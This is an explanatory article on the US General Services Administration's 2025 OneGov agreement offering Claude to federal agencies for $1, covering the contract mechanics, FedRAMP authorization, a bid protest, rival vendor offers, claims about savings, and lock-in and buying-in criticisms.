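# The GSA OneGov agreement offering Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1

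## What the agreement offered, how it was bought and what its security authorization covered

On 12 August 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates and runs shared purchasing contracts for the rest of the government, announced that federal bodies in all three branches could get Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for $1. This was a token charge unrelated to the cost of the service, and it was to last up to a year. The government withdrew the offer in February 2026, GSA reversed the withdrawal in April under a court order, and in October 2026 a 40% discount on metered use replaced the $1 price.

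The deal was part of OneGov, a strategy GSA began in April 2025 to negotiate prices and terms with technology makers as if the government were one buyer. It covered two versions of Claude. Claude for Enterprise is Anthropic's commercial product for organizations. Staff can connect it to their own documents and to programs such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Claude for Government is for sensitive but unclassified federal work, including work with law enforcement files and "controlled unclassified information", a broad category of material that agencies must still protect.

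### The terms of 12 August 2025

According to GSA (2025), each eligible agency that participated would get both products for $1. Anthropic would also provide technical support to help agencies use Claude, and access to its "frontier models", the industry's term for the most capable systems at the time, with updates as new ones came out. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* described the same package and gave its term as one year.

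GSA's announcement defined the executive part of the offer as "federal civilian executive", which leaves out the Defense Department, although its headline referred to all branches and its subheading to "all federal employees". Congress and the judiciary could join "pending their approval", so on the day of the announcement only the civilian executive agencies had a clear way to order.

The phrase "all three branches" describes only who was eligible, because in their announcements about the deal, neither GSA nor Anthropic said whether any congressional office or court took up the offer. In *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), published as the $1 price was running out, Anthropic counted approximately 500 federal, state and local government organizations among Claude's users. Its examples were Utah, several unnamed state officials, a federal security team and a "major agency", and included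 no congressional office or court. This is weak evidence that none signed up, since Anthropic left nearly all of its federal customers unnamed.

### A new price on an old contract

On 12 August, GSA changed a price on an existing contract with another party. It did not buy anything that day or sign a new contract with Anthropic.

The contract is part of the Multiple Award Schedule (the Schedule), GSA's set of long-term, government-wide contracts with pre-approved sellers. Agencies order from the Schedule on terms GSA has already set. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025), this saves each agency months of negotiation. Carahsoft, an information technology reseller, sells products from more than 300 companies through its Schedule contract.

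The sequence of events is known in some detail because Ask Sage, a rival AI company, challenged the deal before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which decides protests against federal contract awards. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GSA first modified Carahsoft's contract in July 2025 to add Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. GSA made the addition public on 5 August. A second modification then cut the price of the two products to $1 for one year, and GSA announced this price on 12 August as an "agreement with Anthropic". Each agency that wanted Claude still had to place its own order with Carahsoft.

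The agreement set a standing price for Claude but did not require any agency to use it. GSA made the deal with a reseller, which was somewhat at odds with OneGov's preference for dealing directly with manufacturers, as Ask Sage complained. The use of a modification instead of a new award was also important when GAO considered the protest.

It was less clear how legislative and judicial agencies could buy Claude. GSA told them to buy on the agreement's terms through "their designated contract vehicles", meaning the purchasing contracts they normally use. But the reseller, Carahsoft, described the $1 deal in its purchase guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*, as available "exclusively" on its own GSA Schedule contract, while listing judicial and legislative agencies as eligible. Perhaps Carahsoft would have honored the price on another contract, but neither GSA's announcement nor Carahsoft's guide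 explained how that would work.

### The small print

The purchase guide is a single page, and it is a good deal less generous than the press release. Carahsoft repeated GSA's promise of frontier models with continuous updates, and then, a few lines down, limited the offer to "Haiku and Sonnet base models only". In August 2025 Anthropic sold Claude in three sizes, of which Haiku was the smallest, Sonnet the middle one and Opus the largest and most expensive. The $1 offer left out Opus. Sonnet was a strong model, so GSA's phrase was not exactly false, but an agency that read only the press release would have expected the top of the range. ("Base model" is a puzzle too. In machine learning it usually means a raw model, before the training that makes it follow instructions, and Carahsoft can hardly have meant that. It probably meant the standard models without extras.)

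The limit applied to both products, and the reseller's longer web page, Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, states it separately under each. How strictly anyone enforced it later is uncertain. By mid-2026 Anthropic was telling public-sector customers, in a list of questions and answers, that it updated Claude for Government with its latest commercial models. In September 2026, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (Alder, 2026) reported that the company's newest frontier model was available there. The product therefore offered more than Haiku and Sonnet by then, but Carahsoft kept the limit to those two models in the edition of its guide covering that month. Under Carahsoft's wording, customers paying $1 could not use the other models.

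GSA had offered "up to a full year" of access, but the actual length depended on when an agency ordered. Under the original terms, Carahsoft set both the offer and the access to expire after 10 August 2026, whenever an agency had joined. That was two days short of a year from the announcement, so no agency that ordered on or after 12 August 2025 could have had the full twelve months. An agency that spent five months on internal approvals and ordered in January would have had about seven months. Later extensions moved the end date, first to 30 September 2026 and then to 31 October.

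Sources give different units for the $1 price. In August 2025 GSA priced the offer per agency and Carahsoft priced it per organization, which is much the same. A year later the price was per user. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported a "$1 per user deal" based on GSA's website, which did list Claude at "$1 per User". Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, used the same unit in October. Anthropic's mid-2026 answers to customers describe a "$1/month" offer without indicating whether the dollar covered one user or the whole agency for a month.

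Neither GSA nor Anthropic appears to have publicly announced or explained the change, and it is hard to date. A later edition of Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, which ran to 30 September 2026, still used the phrase "price per organization", so the reseller and the agency seem to have been describing the same offer differently at the same time. The contract price may have changed during 2026 and the guide had not yet been updated, or only the wording on a website may have changed.

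The price was nominal on any reading of the terms. Anthropic gave the ordinary price of Claude for Government in mid-2026 as $60 per seat per month, or $7.2 million a year for an agency with 10,000 users. Under the August 2025 terms, that agency would pay $1. At $1 per user it would pay $10,000, and at $1 per user per month, the least favorable reading, it would pay $120,000 a year, still a discount of about 98%. In practice, a per-user price requires a headcount and a budget line, however small, while a flat $1 per agency lets an agency give Claude to everyone without counting users or finding more money.

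In its mid-2026 answers, Anthropic also described the $1 offer more narrowly, as covering Claude for Government "only". The August 2025 offer had included Claude for Enterprise as well, and Carahsoft continued to list both. Which product an agency could get mattered because the two had very different security standing.

### What FedRAMP High certifies, and whose authorization it was

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) gives the government a standard way to assess the security of cloud services, so that each agency does not have to start its own assessment from scratch. It authorizes services at Low, Moderate or High, depending on how much harm a failure could cause. High is for unclassified systems where a breach, data corruption or an outage could have severe or catastrophic effects.

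FedRAMP authorization applies to a cloud service, meaning a particular system with its servers, software and access controls, and an AI model cannot hold one. Anthropic's page for public-sector buyers, *Claude for government*, describes models as software components that run inside authorized environments. Saying "Claude is FedRAMP High" is therefore imprecise, because the same model can be available in one product that has the authorization and in another that does not, as was the case with the $1 offer. FedRAMP covers security, so an authorization does not show whether Claude's answers are accurate enough for tasks such as reviewing benefit claims.

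Before using the product, each agency must also grant its own authority to operate, a formal decision by one of its officials to accept the risk of running a system with the agency's data. The $1 price did not shorten this step. GSA's *Buy SI*, a buying guide from November 2026 (SI is "super intelligence", GSA's current term for AI), sends agencies to their own IT security teams for it and encourages them to build on authorities that other agencies have already granted. Anthropic evidently wanted to make the step easier. Its *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) advertised audit logs and documentation meant to support it.

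In August 2025, Claude for Government was almost certainly covered by the security authorization of Palantir, a large data-analysis contractor. The two companies had announced in April 2025 that Anthropic would join FedStart, a Palantir program that lets other firms run their software inside an environment Palantir has already taken through the federal authorization process. FedScoop reported at the time that Anthropic had shown interest in its own authorization but was still relying on partners. Palantir said in a Business Wire release that Google Cloud would host the Claude application and that federal employees would get it "in the coming months".

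Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that Claude for Government runs on FedStart, and that buyers will find its authorization in FedRAMP's public marketplace under Palantir's name, in an entry for "Supporting Services". The main Palantir entry, FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, has a certification at High dated 19 November 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* listed Claude for Government at FedRAMP High but did not name a host. It probably ran on FedStart then too, since the arrangement is unlikely to have changed after April 2025 and changed back by 2026, but this is an inference from the earlier and later dates.

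Relying on another company's authorization is not improper, because the agency's data still sits in an environment that federal assessors have examined, as authorization is meant to ensure. But the security claim in GSA's press release depended on that other company, which GSA did not mention.

### What general availability added

On 30 September 2026 Anthropic declared Claude for Government "generally available". The announcement concerned features, and does not quite mean that the product had been unfinished or unauthorized throughout the $1 offer. Until 7 July 2026 Claude for Government had neither Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and changing software, nor Cowork, which carries out tasks on the files on a user's computer. Anthropic released both that day in a public beta, inside a desktop version of Claude for Government. Alder had explained in advance that general availability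 would mean these tools were officially ready for widespread use. *Claude for Government is now generally available* also announced early access to a command-line version of Claude Code and to Claude inside Microsoft 365.

The security level remained High after the announcement. Anthropic could now advertise "near-feature parity" with its commercial products, but some gaps remained, and in November 2026 there was still no web or mobile version. The near-parity version became generally available only a month before the $1 price ended, so for most of the $1 period the authorized product had fewer features than the one private companies were buying.

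### Claude for Enterprise, and Ask Sage's allegation

Claude for Enterprise had no FedRAMP authorization in August 2025 and still had none when the offer ended. In its announcement of 27 October 2026, Anthropic described the product as "in process" for FedRAMP Moderate, one level below High, through a newer track called FedRAMP 20x. A month later, Anthropic had no confirmed authorization date to share. The company has an outside assessor's letter measuring the product against a federal standard for controlled unclassified information. It warns that the letter is not a government authorization and leaves customers to judge whether it is enough.

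An agency could easily have missed that only Claude for Government had FedRAMP High authorization. GSA accurately claimed it for that product alone, but didn't say whether Claude for Enterprise had it. Carahsoft, the reseller, was less careful. Its guide opens by advertising "FedRAMP High authorization" and names both products in the same sentence, so a hurried reader would think it applied to both. Further down, Carahsoft lists only SOC 2, a commercial auditing standard, and GDPR, the European privacy law, for Claude for Enterprise.

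Three days after the announcement, Ask Sage protested to GAO against the Claude deal and a similar one with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, told the trade press that the products were commercial versions that had not gone through FedRAMP, and that GSA was misleading agencies by making them look like federal ones. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) gives the fullest account. The most specific passage it quotes, about a service running on a public cloud without federal security authorizations, concerns ChatGPT, not Claude.

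The allegation was true of Claude for Enterprise, and remained true more than a year later. It was wrong about Claude for Government, at least if the Palantir arrangement was in place by August 2025, as it very likely was. Chaillan seems to have mistakenly treated the two offers as one case, even though GSA's deal with Anthropic included a separate federal version with its own authorization. GSA and Carahsoft contributed to the confusion by selling an authorized and an unauthorized product together for $1.

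Ask Sage also objected that the products did not meet the rules for export-controlled military data, known as ITAR. Anthropic's guidance supports this objection, since it directs customers with such data to Claude through Amazon's government cloud, which was not in the $1 offer. Chaillan claimed that the dollar bought only the user interface and that agencies would pay regular fees for secure access to the models. That is fair for agencies that wanted to build their own tools on Claude, which they would have to do through Amazon or Google at their usual rates, but not for agencies whose staff wanted to use Claude for Government as it came. The objection that the products had not passed the Defense Department's security requirements had little force, because the offer was for civilian agencies.

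In December 2025, GAO dismissed Ask Sage's protest against the Claude offer without considering whether the products were secure enough to sell. GAO's summary of the protest includes the export-control argument but no argument about FedRAMP, although Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports that Ask Sage's filings also listed a missing FedRAMP certification as a failing.

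## The case for a nominal price, and the rival offers of 2025

Agencies had to complete their security reviews regardless of Claude's price, but GSA and Anthropic argued that price was an obstacle too. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was "removing cost barriers" to give the government the same AI that companies already used. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said in GSA's press release that the government "shouldn't have to choose between capability and affordability".

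### Why charge a dollar

The best argument for the price is that it let agencies try the product. Agencies normally have to find the money and run a purchase before their staff can use new software on real work. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said the AI deals as a group were made because agencies wanted to "try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". GSA published this explanation with hindsight in 2026, when it was replacing OpenAI's $1 offer, but Josh Gruenbaum, who ran the same office in 2025, had said something similar at the time. In Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*, he expected agencies to "crawl, walk, run", starting with help desks and call centers.

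Figures from OpenAI show why a trial could be worthwhile. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) reported that Pennsylvania state employees in a pilot saved about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1* put the usual price of ChatGPT Enterprise at about $60 per user per month. That would be roughly 32 hours of work saved a month for $60, so an agency that believed the figure should have been happy to pay full price. But the figure came from the seller and described a different workforce. An agency could only find out whether it held for its own staff by letting them use the tool, and at $1 it could do so without first defending a budget request.

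Small agencies had another reason to like the price. Maginative also reported that ChatGPT Enterprise normally came with a minimum of 150 users and a 12-month contract, so a commission with 40 staff would have had to pay for 150 seats, or about $108,000 a year. With a flat charge per agency, it would have received the same terms as the largest department without negotiating. GSA's *OneGov IT*, the program's website for buyers, says that agencies often pay different rates for identical products and that a single negotiated price ends this.

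GSA also tied the deal to three White House policies:

- America's AI Action Plan, of July 2025, calls for faster adoption of AI across government.
- Memorandum M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget, is about speeding up agencies' own use of AI while keeping governance and public trust.
- Memorandum M-25-22, from the same office, is about buying AI efficiently.

The offer plainly suited these policies, though it doesn't follow that a token price was the best way to carry them out.

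The government already had a free way to experiment, which weakens the trial argument. GSA launched USAi, its own platform for testing language models, in the same month as the Claude deal. In GovExec's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026), GSA's deputy administrator, Mike Lynch, described the discounted deals as a follow-up for agencies that had experimented on USAi. By his account the trial came before OneGov, which isn't quite what Stanton said. Still, only several thousand federal employees had used USAi by May 2026, and an agency probably learns more from giving a whole office an assistant connected to its own documents than from using a test platform.

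### Six offers in fifteen weeks

On 5 August 2025 GSA announced that Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were joining the Schedule. OpenAI's $1 offer followed a day later, and in GSA's announcement Gruenbaum encouraged other American AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead". Anthropic announced the same price within a week, and Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025) described it as following in OpenAI's footsteps. The order of the announcements supports this, but Axios (2025) had reported on 5 August, before OpenAI's deal was public, that Anthropic planned to charge the government as little as $1. Axios relied on a single source close to Anthropic, who said the company had not yet told the government. Anthropic may have heard what OpenAI was planning, but it chose its price before OpenAI's announcement.

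Four more companies followed by November. The table gives the terms as GSA announced them.

| Announced (2025) | Product | Price | Duration | Eligible bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year | Executive branch agencies |
| 12 August | Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Up to one year | Civilian executive agencies; Congress and the courts, pending their approval |
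| 21 August | Google: Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | "Through 2026" | Federal agencies |
| 2 September | Microsoft: Microsoft 365 Copilot | Free | Up to 12 months, with sign-up through September 2026 | Federal agencies with Microsoft's G5 license |
| 25 September | xAI: Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| 19 November | Perplexity: Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | 18 months | Federal agencies |

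Some of the end dates are less certain than they appear. GSA later listed Google's offer as expiring on 30 September 2026, the last day of the government's fiscal year, so "through 2026" may have meant through fiscal year 2026. It listed Perplexity's as expiring at the end of March 2027, about 16 months after the announcement.

Anthropic's offer differed from its rivals' mainly by including Congress and the courts. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT only to the executive branch workforce, and GSA still listed it that way in February 2026. Anthropic also included a version of Claude authorized at the FedRAMP High security level, while neither GSA nor OpenAI mentioned FedRAMP when they announced the ChatGPT deal. Anthropic's lead was short, however, because Google's cloud products already had FedRAMP High authorization, and by February GSA listed Gemini as open to "all federal" buyers. Including the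 other two branches may also have made little difference if no office or court there signed up.

Google charged less than $1 and offered more. The package GSA (2025) announced included enterprise search, image and video generation, the NotebookLM research tool and ready-made AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Under the terms GSA announced for Microsoft, Copilot was free, but only for agencies already paying for G5, a Microsoft license with advanced security features. After the first year they would get "substantial discounts", so they knew in advance that Copilot would not stay free.

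xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, competed on time. GSA billed its offer as the "lowest price and longest duration to date", overlooking Microsoft's free year. xAI also promised engineers to help agencies set up Grok, and an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that met FedRAMP and Defense Department standards, with more features and higher usage limits. The 42-cent product was therefore an entry tier, and an agency with sensitive work would have needed the next one up. Perplexity, which sells an AI search and research tool, had the lowest price above zero. According to GSA (2025), it was also the first to sell directly to the government, as OneGov preferred.

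The price cuts themselves hardly mattered to buyers. If a hundred agencies had each placed an order, the difference between $1 and 25 cents would have totaled $75. An agency would have gained more from the longer term, the extra features or the help with setup.

### What the vendors stood to gain

Analysts mostly saw the offers as an investment. Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) called them a bet that nearly free access would lead to profitable federal contracts. The firm's follow-up, *LLMs on sale* (2025), compared them to "land and expand", the sales strategy of winning a customer with a low price and selling it more later. It predicted headlines accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of gouging the government once the $1 offers expired.

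*Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* (Shadid, 2025) pointed to Palantir, which began with small pilot projects and later won an Army contract worth about $10 billion over ten years. The comparison is a bit loose, because Palantir's software holds and organizes an agency's data and agencies have rebuilt their work around it, while an assistant that drafts and summarizes is easier to replace. Shadid would reply that AI agents will change this as they take over casework and research.

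The vendors could also gain without charging the government more later. Shadid thought the deals would give Anthropic and Google prestige, a kind of official seal of approval, and Axios noted that the government's use of AI can influence other industries. After xAI joined, Fortune (2025) described a fight over which models would "dominate Washington". If a bank or a hospital chain buys Claude partly because federal agencies use it, Anthropic benefits even if every agency leaves after a year. But Constellation Research expected large companies such as Walmart to see the federal price and demand cuts too, so the offers could have cost the vendors more than the computing power they gave away.

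Shadid also considered whether the government was using its influence to get vital technology very cheaply, and dismissed that explanation as plausible but "too timid". It deserves more credit, because six companies made near-free offers within four months, and having that many sellers to choose from puts a buyer in a good position to bargain.

### Whether rival offers protect the buyer

None of the six companies got an exclusive deal. GSA says on its OneGov website that the program does not create lock-in, or dependence on one supplier, because agencies choose their own products and vendors still compete for each order. Gruenbaum likewise said Google's offer gave agencies "vital flexibility".

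A stronger version of this argument is that nominal prices let agencies compare rival assistants. Few agencies would pay for two at ordinary prices. At $60 per employee per month for each product, ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Government would together cost $1.44 million a year for 1,000 employees. In August 2025 the pair cost $2. An agency could give both to the same people, see which they preferred for which work, and go into the renewal with evidence and a working alternative. A vendor has good reason to keep its price down if it knows the customer already has a rival's product installed. Constellation Research expected prices to fall anyway, since many models were becoming good enough for ordinary work.

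For this to hold at renewal, agencies must have run more than one product. The prices make that look more likely than it is, because each product needs its own authority to operate, and getting one takes the usual staff time. Someone must also have measured the results. GSA's purchase page recommends doing so, starting with a small group of users, but GSA did not announce this as a condition of the $1 offers. Staff must also be able to move their documents, instructions and habits to the other product without much trouble, and that product must be affordable when the first one's price rises.

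In August 2026, GSA listed the same expiry date, 30 September, for the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini offers, so it was doubtful that agencies would still have a cheap alternative when Claude's $1 price ended. An agency can't use ChatGPT's $1 price to resist a higher price for Claude if both offers end on the same day, although it can ask all the vendors for new prices at once. Google ended up keeping Gemini at 47 cents into 2027, while Claude and ChatGPT moved to metered discounts. Gemini was therefore a cheap alternative for a few months, but mainly for agencies that had already done the security work for it.

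### Counting the savings

When GSA announced OpenAI's new terms in 2026, it said OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion since the program began. It attributed about $1.4 billion of this to AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which works out to about $400 per employee.

In Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026), a GSA spokesperson explained how the agency calculates savings. GSA subtracts the price the buying agency paid from the vendor's commercial list price and multiplies the difference by the quantity. Where GSA has no transaction data, it adds the savings that vendors report. The spokesperson called the result "estimated cost avoidance", a more careful phrase than "savings", and gave no list price for any AI product.

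ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Government both ordinarily cost $60 a month per user, which allows a rough check of the figure. At that rate, access for 3.5 million people would cost about $2.5 billion a year, so GSA can't simply have counted a full year at $60 for everyone. Its total matches a little under seven months per person. Perhaps it counted part years, since agencies joined at different times, or used lower list prices for some products. The formula also doesn't suit these deals well, because an order for a whole agency is a quantity of one, and vendors don't normally have a list price for "one agency". Somebody had to supply a number of users, possibly the vendors, who benefit from a large figure.

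The bigger problem is that a discount from list price saves money only if the agency would otherwise have bought the product. The agency in the earlier example has 10,000 staff and an ordinary Claude bill of $7.2 million a year. If it would have bought only 500 seats without the offer, for $360,000, then it saved $360,000, but GSA's method, applied to the whole staff, would give a saving of $7.2 million. Access for the other 9,500 people may be quite valuable, but it doesn't leave the agency with any more money than before.

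GSA's method is reasonable for Adobe or Microsoft licenses that agencies buy every year, but much less so for AI assistants. If agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to it, as Stanton's rationale holds, they would not have bought millions of seats at full price. The more the $1 price drew in agencies that would otherwise have waited, the stronger the case for it as a trial, but the smaller the true savings.

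GSA may also have failed to count some savings. Birgit Smeltzer, director of its Office of IT Products, said in Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026) that agencies might have used OneGov prices to bargain on their own contracts elsewhere. Those savings would be more credible because the agencies were already buying.

In May 2026 Smeltzer told a conference that agencies had placed "more than 120 orders" for OneGov's AI products, bringing "availability" to about 3.4 million people, GovExec reported. These figures cover every vendor, and Smeltzer did not say how many orders were for Claude. The average is about 28,000 people per order, so a few very large departments probably account for most of those people. The buyers included the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State.

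GSA's count of 3.4 million exceeds the 2.25 million that Constellation Research, citing the Congressional Budget Office, gave for the civilian federal workforce. GSA must therefore have included military personnel or contractors, or counted some people twice because their agency ordered two products. Double counting would overstate the reach, but it would also be a sign that some agencies could compare products side by side.

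The 3.4 million figure also counts everyone with access to ChatGPT, including employees who have never opened it. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed over 1 million users in August 2026, but this included state and local governments. At the same event, Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official, said OneGov had been "tremendous in order to really prove value". This is encouraging, but Sage gave no measurements and did not single out Claude.

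## The case against a nominal price, and the protest that failed

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, made the fullest case against the $1 price in a March 2026 paper. Her paper covered all the OneGov AI promotions, but the argument fits the Claude offer well. In a passage quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers* (2026), she wrote that a nominal price makes a deal "sound exciting and low risk", while the real costs "arrive later".

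### How a cheap year could weaken the buyer

Because the product costs almost nothing, an agency adopts it sooner and more widely than it would at full price. Staff then build it into their work by saving projects and instructions in it, writing procedures that depend on it and getting used to how it answers. Meanwhile the agency loses some of its own capacity, because nobody keeps up the skills for work that the assistant now does. When the promotion ends, the agency must either pay what the vendor asks or go through what Tillipman calls "unwinding months of institutional dependency". The vendor knows the agency faces this choice, and the agency joined without knowing the renewal price.

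The missing renewal price is the easiest part of the case to check. In August 2026, with the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini offers about to expire, FedScoop reported on the renewal information on Carahsoft's pages. Gemini customers would pay per user, and ChatGPT's price would depend on the number of users. For Claude, Carahsoft gave only the date when access would end. Tillipman had compared resellers' published prices and found that prices could rise substantially after a promotion, and that vendors had mostly not disclosed their renewal terms. FedScoop also reported that Birgit Smeltzer of GSA said prices would "eventually increase", which didn't give agencies a figure to budget for.

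GSA announced new terms for ChatGPT on 10 September, twenty days before the old ones were due to end. Anthropic announced Claude's on 27 October, four days before the $1 price ended. Some agencies may have learned of the new terms privately before the announcements.

The claim about shrinking capacity is harder to believe over only twelve months, because staff don't forget how to write a memo in that time. The claim is more plausible for software, since an agency that lets Claude write a program may have nobody who understands it. But Claude for Government didn't include Anthropic's coding tool until July 2026.

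The usual theory of switching costs gives a rough estimate of how much leverage an agency loses. A vendor can charge an existing customer as much as a rival would, plus the customer's cost of moving. Suppose a rival assistant costs $40 per user per month, and moving to it would take each employee five hours of work, worth $300. Spread over a one-year contract, that is $25 a month, so the agency would save money by staying with its current vendor at any price below $65. Over three years, the premium falls to about $8 a month.

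The numbers are only illustrative, but on this theory habit lets a vendor charge somewhat more than its rivals, not whatever it likes. The agency has also had a year of service for almost nothing. At Anthropic's list price of $60 a month, that year was worth up to $720 per user, more than the $300 the vendor could recover in the second year. An agency can therefore lose leverage and still benefit overall, unless the premium lasts for years, or the agency never had much use for the product and keeps paying because nobody wants to take it away.

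Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, was more hopeful. He told FedScoop in December 2025 that he didn't expect the price to stay at $1, but did expect vendors to explain their new prices using each agency's usage and the cost of serving it. The usage data would help, since an agency that has never used a product can only guess how much it needs. But the vendor can also use that data to see which agencies can't do without its product.

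### Contracts, data and habits

Lock-in can come from a contract, from technology or from habit, and the Claude offer did not carry these risks equally.

The $1 offer created almost no contractual lock-in, which is when a customer has promised to keep buying or must pay to leave. Access expired on a fixed date, and neither GSA nor Carahsoft published any requirement to renew.

Technical lock-in means that a customer's data or software won't work with another product without costly changes. Claude for Enterprise could connect to an agency's documents, but those documents would stay where they were if the agency disconnected it. Saved projects and instructions are harder to move, though much of their content is ordinary text. An agency that built its own software around Claude would have more to rewrite, but the $1 offer covered the finished assistant, not the separate model access that such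 software needs. Tillipman accepts that the deals may not create traditional technical lock-in to a single product. GSA has also started to address the problem with a standard AI contract clause covering data control and portability, which was open for comment in March 2026, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Tillipman worries most about behavioral lock-in. "Most people just stay with whatever it is," she told a webinar in the summer of 2026, adding that she "would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account. Letting a subscription lapse could annoy an agency's staff and also make the agency less secure, because they may carry on with personal accounts. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved.

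GSA responds to the charge of lock-in by saying that agencies remain free to choose any product. This answers the concern about contractual lock-in but not lock-in through habit, because an agency can be free to leave and still find leaving too much trouble. On its OneGov website, GSA's list of the most common concerns about the program includes reduced competition, disruption for small businesses and slow adoption, but not the price after a promotion ends.

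### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Critics have a precedent in what Microsoft employees called the White House Offer, which ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, investigated in November 2024. After a series of cyberattacks, President Joe Biden asked technology companies in 2021 to help secure the government. Microsoft gave agencies its advanced security tools free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them. The tools came with its G5 license, which cost nearly 60% more than the G3 license that many federal employees used. Microsoft had tried for years to sell agencies the upgrade, without much success.

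The consultants mattered because fewer agencies than Microsoft wanted had taken up an earlier free trial of a single security tool. This time they worked inside the agencies, got the products running and trained the staff. A former sales leader told ProPublica that managers said explicitly that paid renewal was "the end game". According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for G5 when it renewed in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded too. Microsoft's salespeople also advised departments to drop competing products as redundant, and executives at the security companies Trellix and Proofpoint said their companies had lost federal business.

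Microsoft replied that it had answered an urgent request from the administration and that agencies were free to use other vendors. It said they kept the upgrades because they performed well. The Defense Department said it had evaluated several vendors. Much of the inside account comes from unnamed former employees, and Karan Sondhi, who spoke on the record, now works for Trellix. Still, nobody disputes that the Defense Department renewed. People disagree about whether customers stayed because the product was good or because leaving was too hard, though both could be true.

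ProPublica drew the parallel with OneGov in 2026, citing the prices of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and advised agencies to be "wary of freebies". It also quoted GSA's warning to agencies that AI "usage costs can grow quickly" without monitoring.

The parallel with Claude is fairly loose. Microsoft already supplied much of the government's basic software, and its security tools replaced products that agencies would have had to buy and reinstall if they changed their minds. An agency could add Claude without removing anything, and five other companies were making similar offers. Anthropic promised technical support, but neither it nor GSA described consultants working inside agencies. Among the OneGov deals, Microsoft's free year of Copilot is a better match, since only agencies that already had G5 could get it.

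Both products reached agencies through existing contracts. Microsoft treated its free upgrades as "a 100% discount" on its contracts, and GSA added the $1 price for Claude to Carahsoft's. Tillipman told ProPublica in 2024 that free services let the government "bypass a competitive procurement process" and locked it in for later purchases. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that Microsoft's upgrades might count as gifts that federal employees may not accept, though he knew of no earlier case that applied the rule this way. His argument fits Claude less well, because an agency that pays even $1 has formally bought something.

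### The rule on buying-in

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, already covers part of the problem, which it calls "buying-in". Under FAR's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026), a company buys in when it offers a price below its expected costs, expecting to make up the loss either by increasing the contract amount after the award, for example through overpriced changes, or by winning follow-on contracts "at artificially high prices to recover losses".

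The Claude offer was almost certainly below cost, since $1 would hardly cover the computing that even a small office uses. It is much less clear that Anthropic expected to charge artificially high prices later. Giving away a year and then charging the normal commercial price is a loss leader, which isn't obviously the same as planning to overcharge. Anthropic's expectations in August 2025 are not public.

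The rule also does not ban buying-in. FAR's *3.501-2 General* (2026) consists of instructions to contracting officers, who make purchases for the government. They must take "appropriate action" to stop a company recovering its losses through change orders or through follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis". They should also seek a price commitment that covers as much of the whole program as is practical, using either a multiyear contract at one total price or priced options, which set in advance what the government will pay if it buys more.

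The instruction about follow-on contracts gives little protection here because contracting officers rarely do cost analysis, which examines a seller's own costs and profit, for commercial products. They compare the price with the market instead. The instruction about price commitments fits the Claude deal closely. GSA could have asked Anthropic for a maximum price in the second year, and if it got one, neither GSA nor Carahsoft published it.

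This is the strongest of the criticisms. GSA could fairly answer that AI prices change quickly and that a price fixed in August 2025 might have become a bad bargain, but a maximum would have let agencies pay less if market prices fell. Anthropic might have refused to set a maximum, or set it so high that it had no effect. If it had refused, agencies would at least have known that before they signed up.

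The recent rewrite of the FAR kept the rule on buying-in. According to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025), the FAR Council posted new text for Part 3 on 11 September 2025, a month after the Claude deal. The buying-in section in *FAR Overhaul* differs from the old one only in a few cross-references and some punctuation. In June 2026 the council began formal rulemaking to make the rewrite permanent. The law firm Wiley called the changes to Part 3 "primarily stylistic" in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The proposed deletions described in Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026) do not include the buying-in rule.

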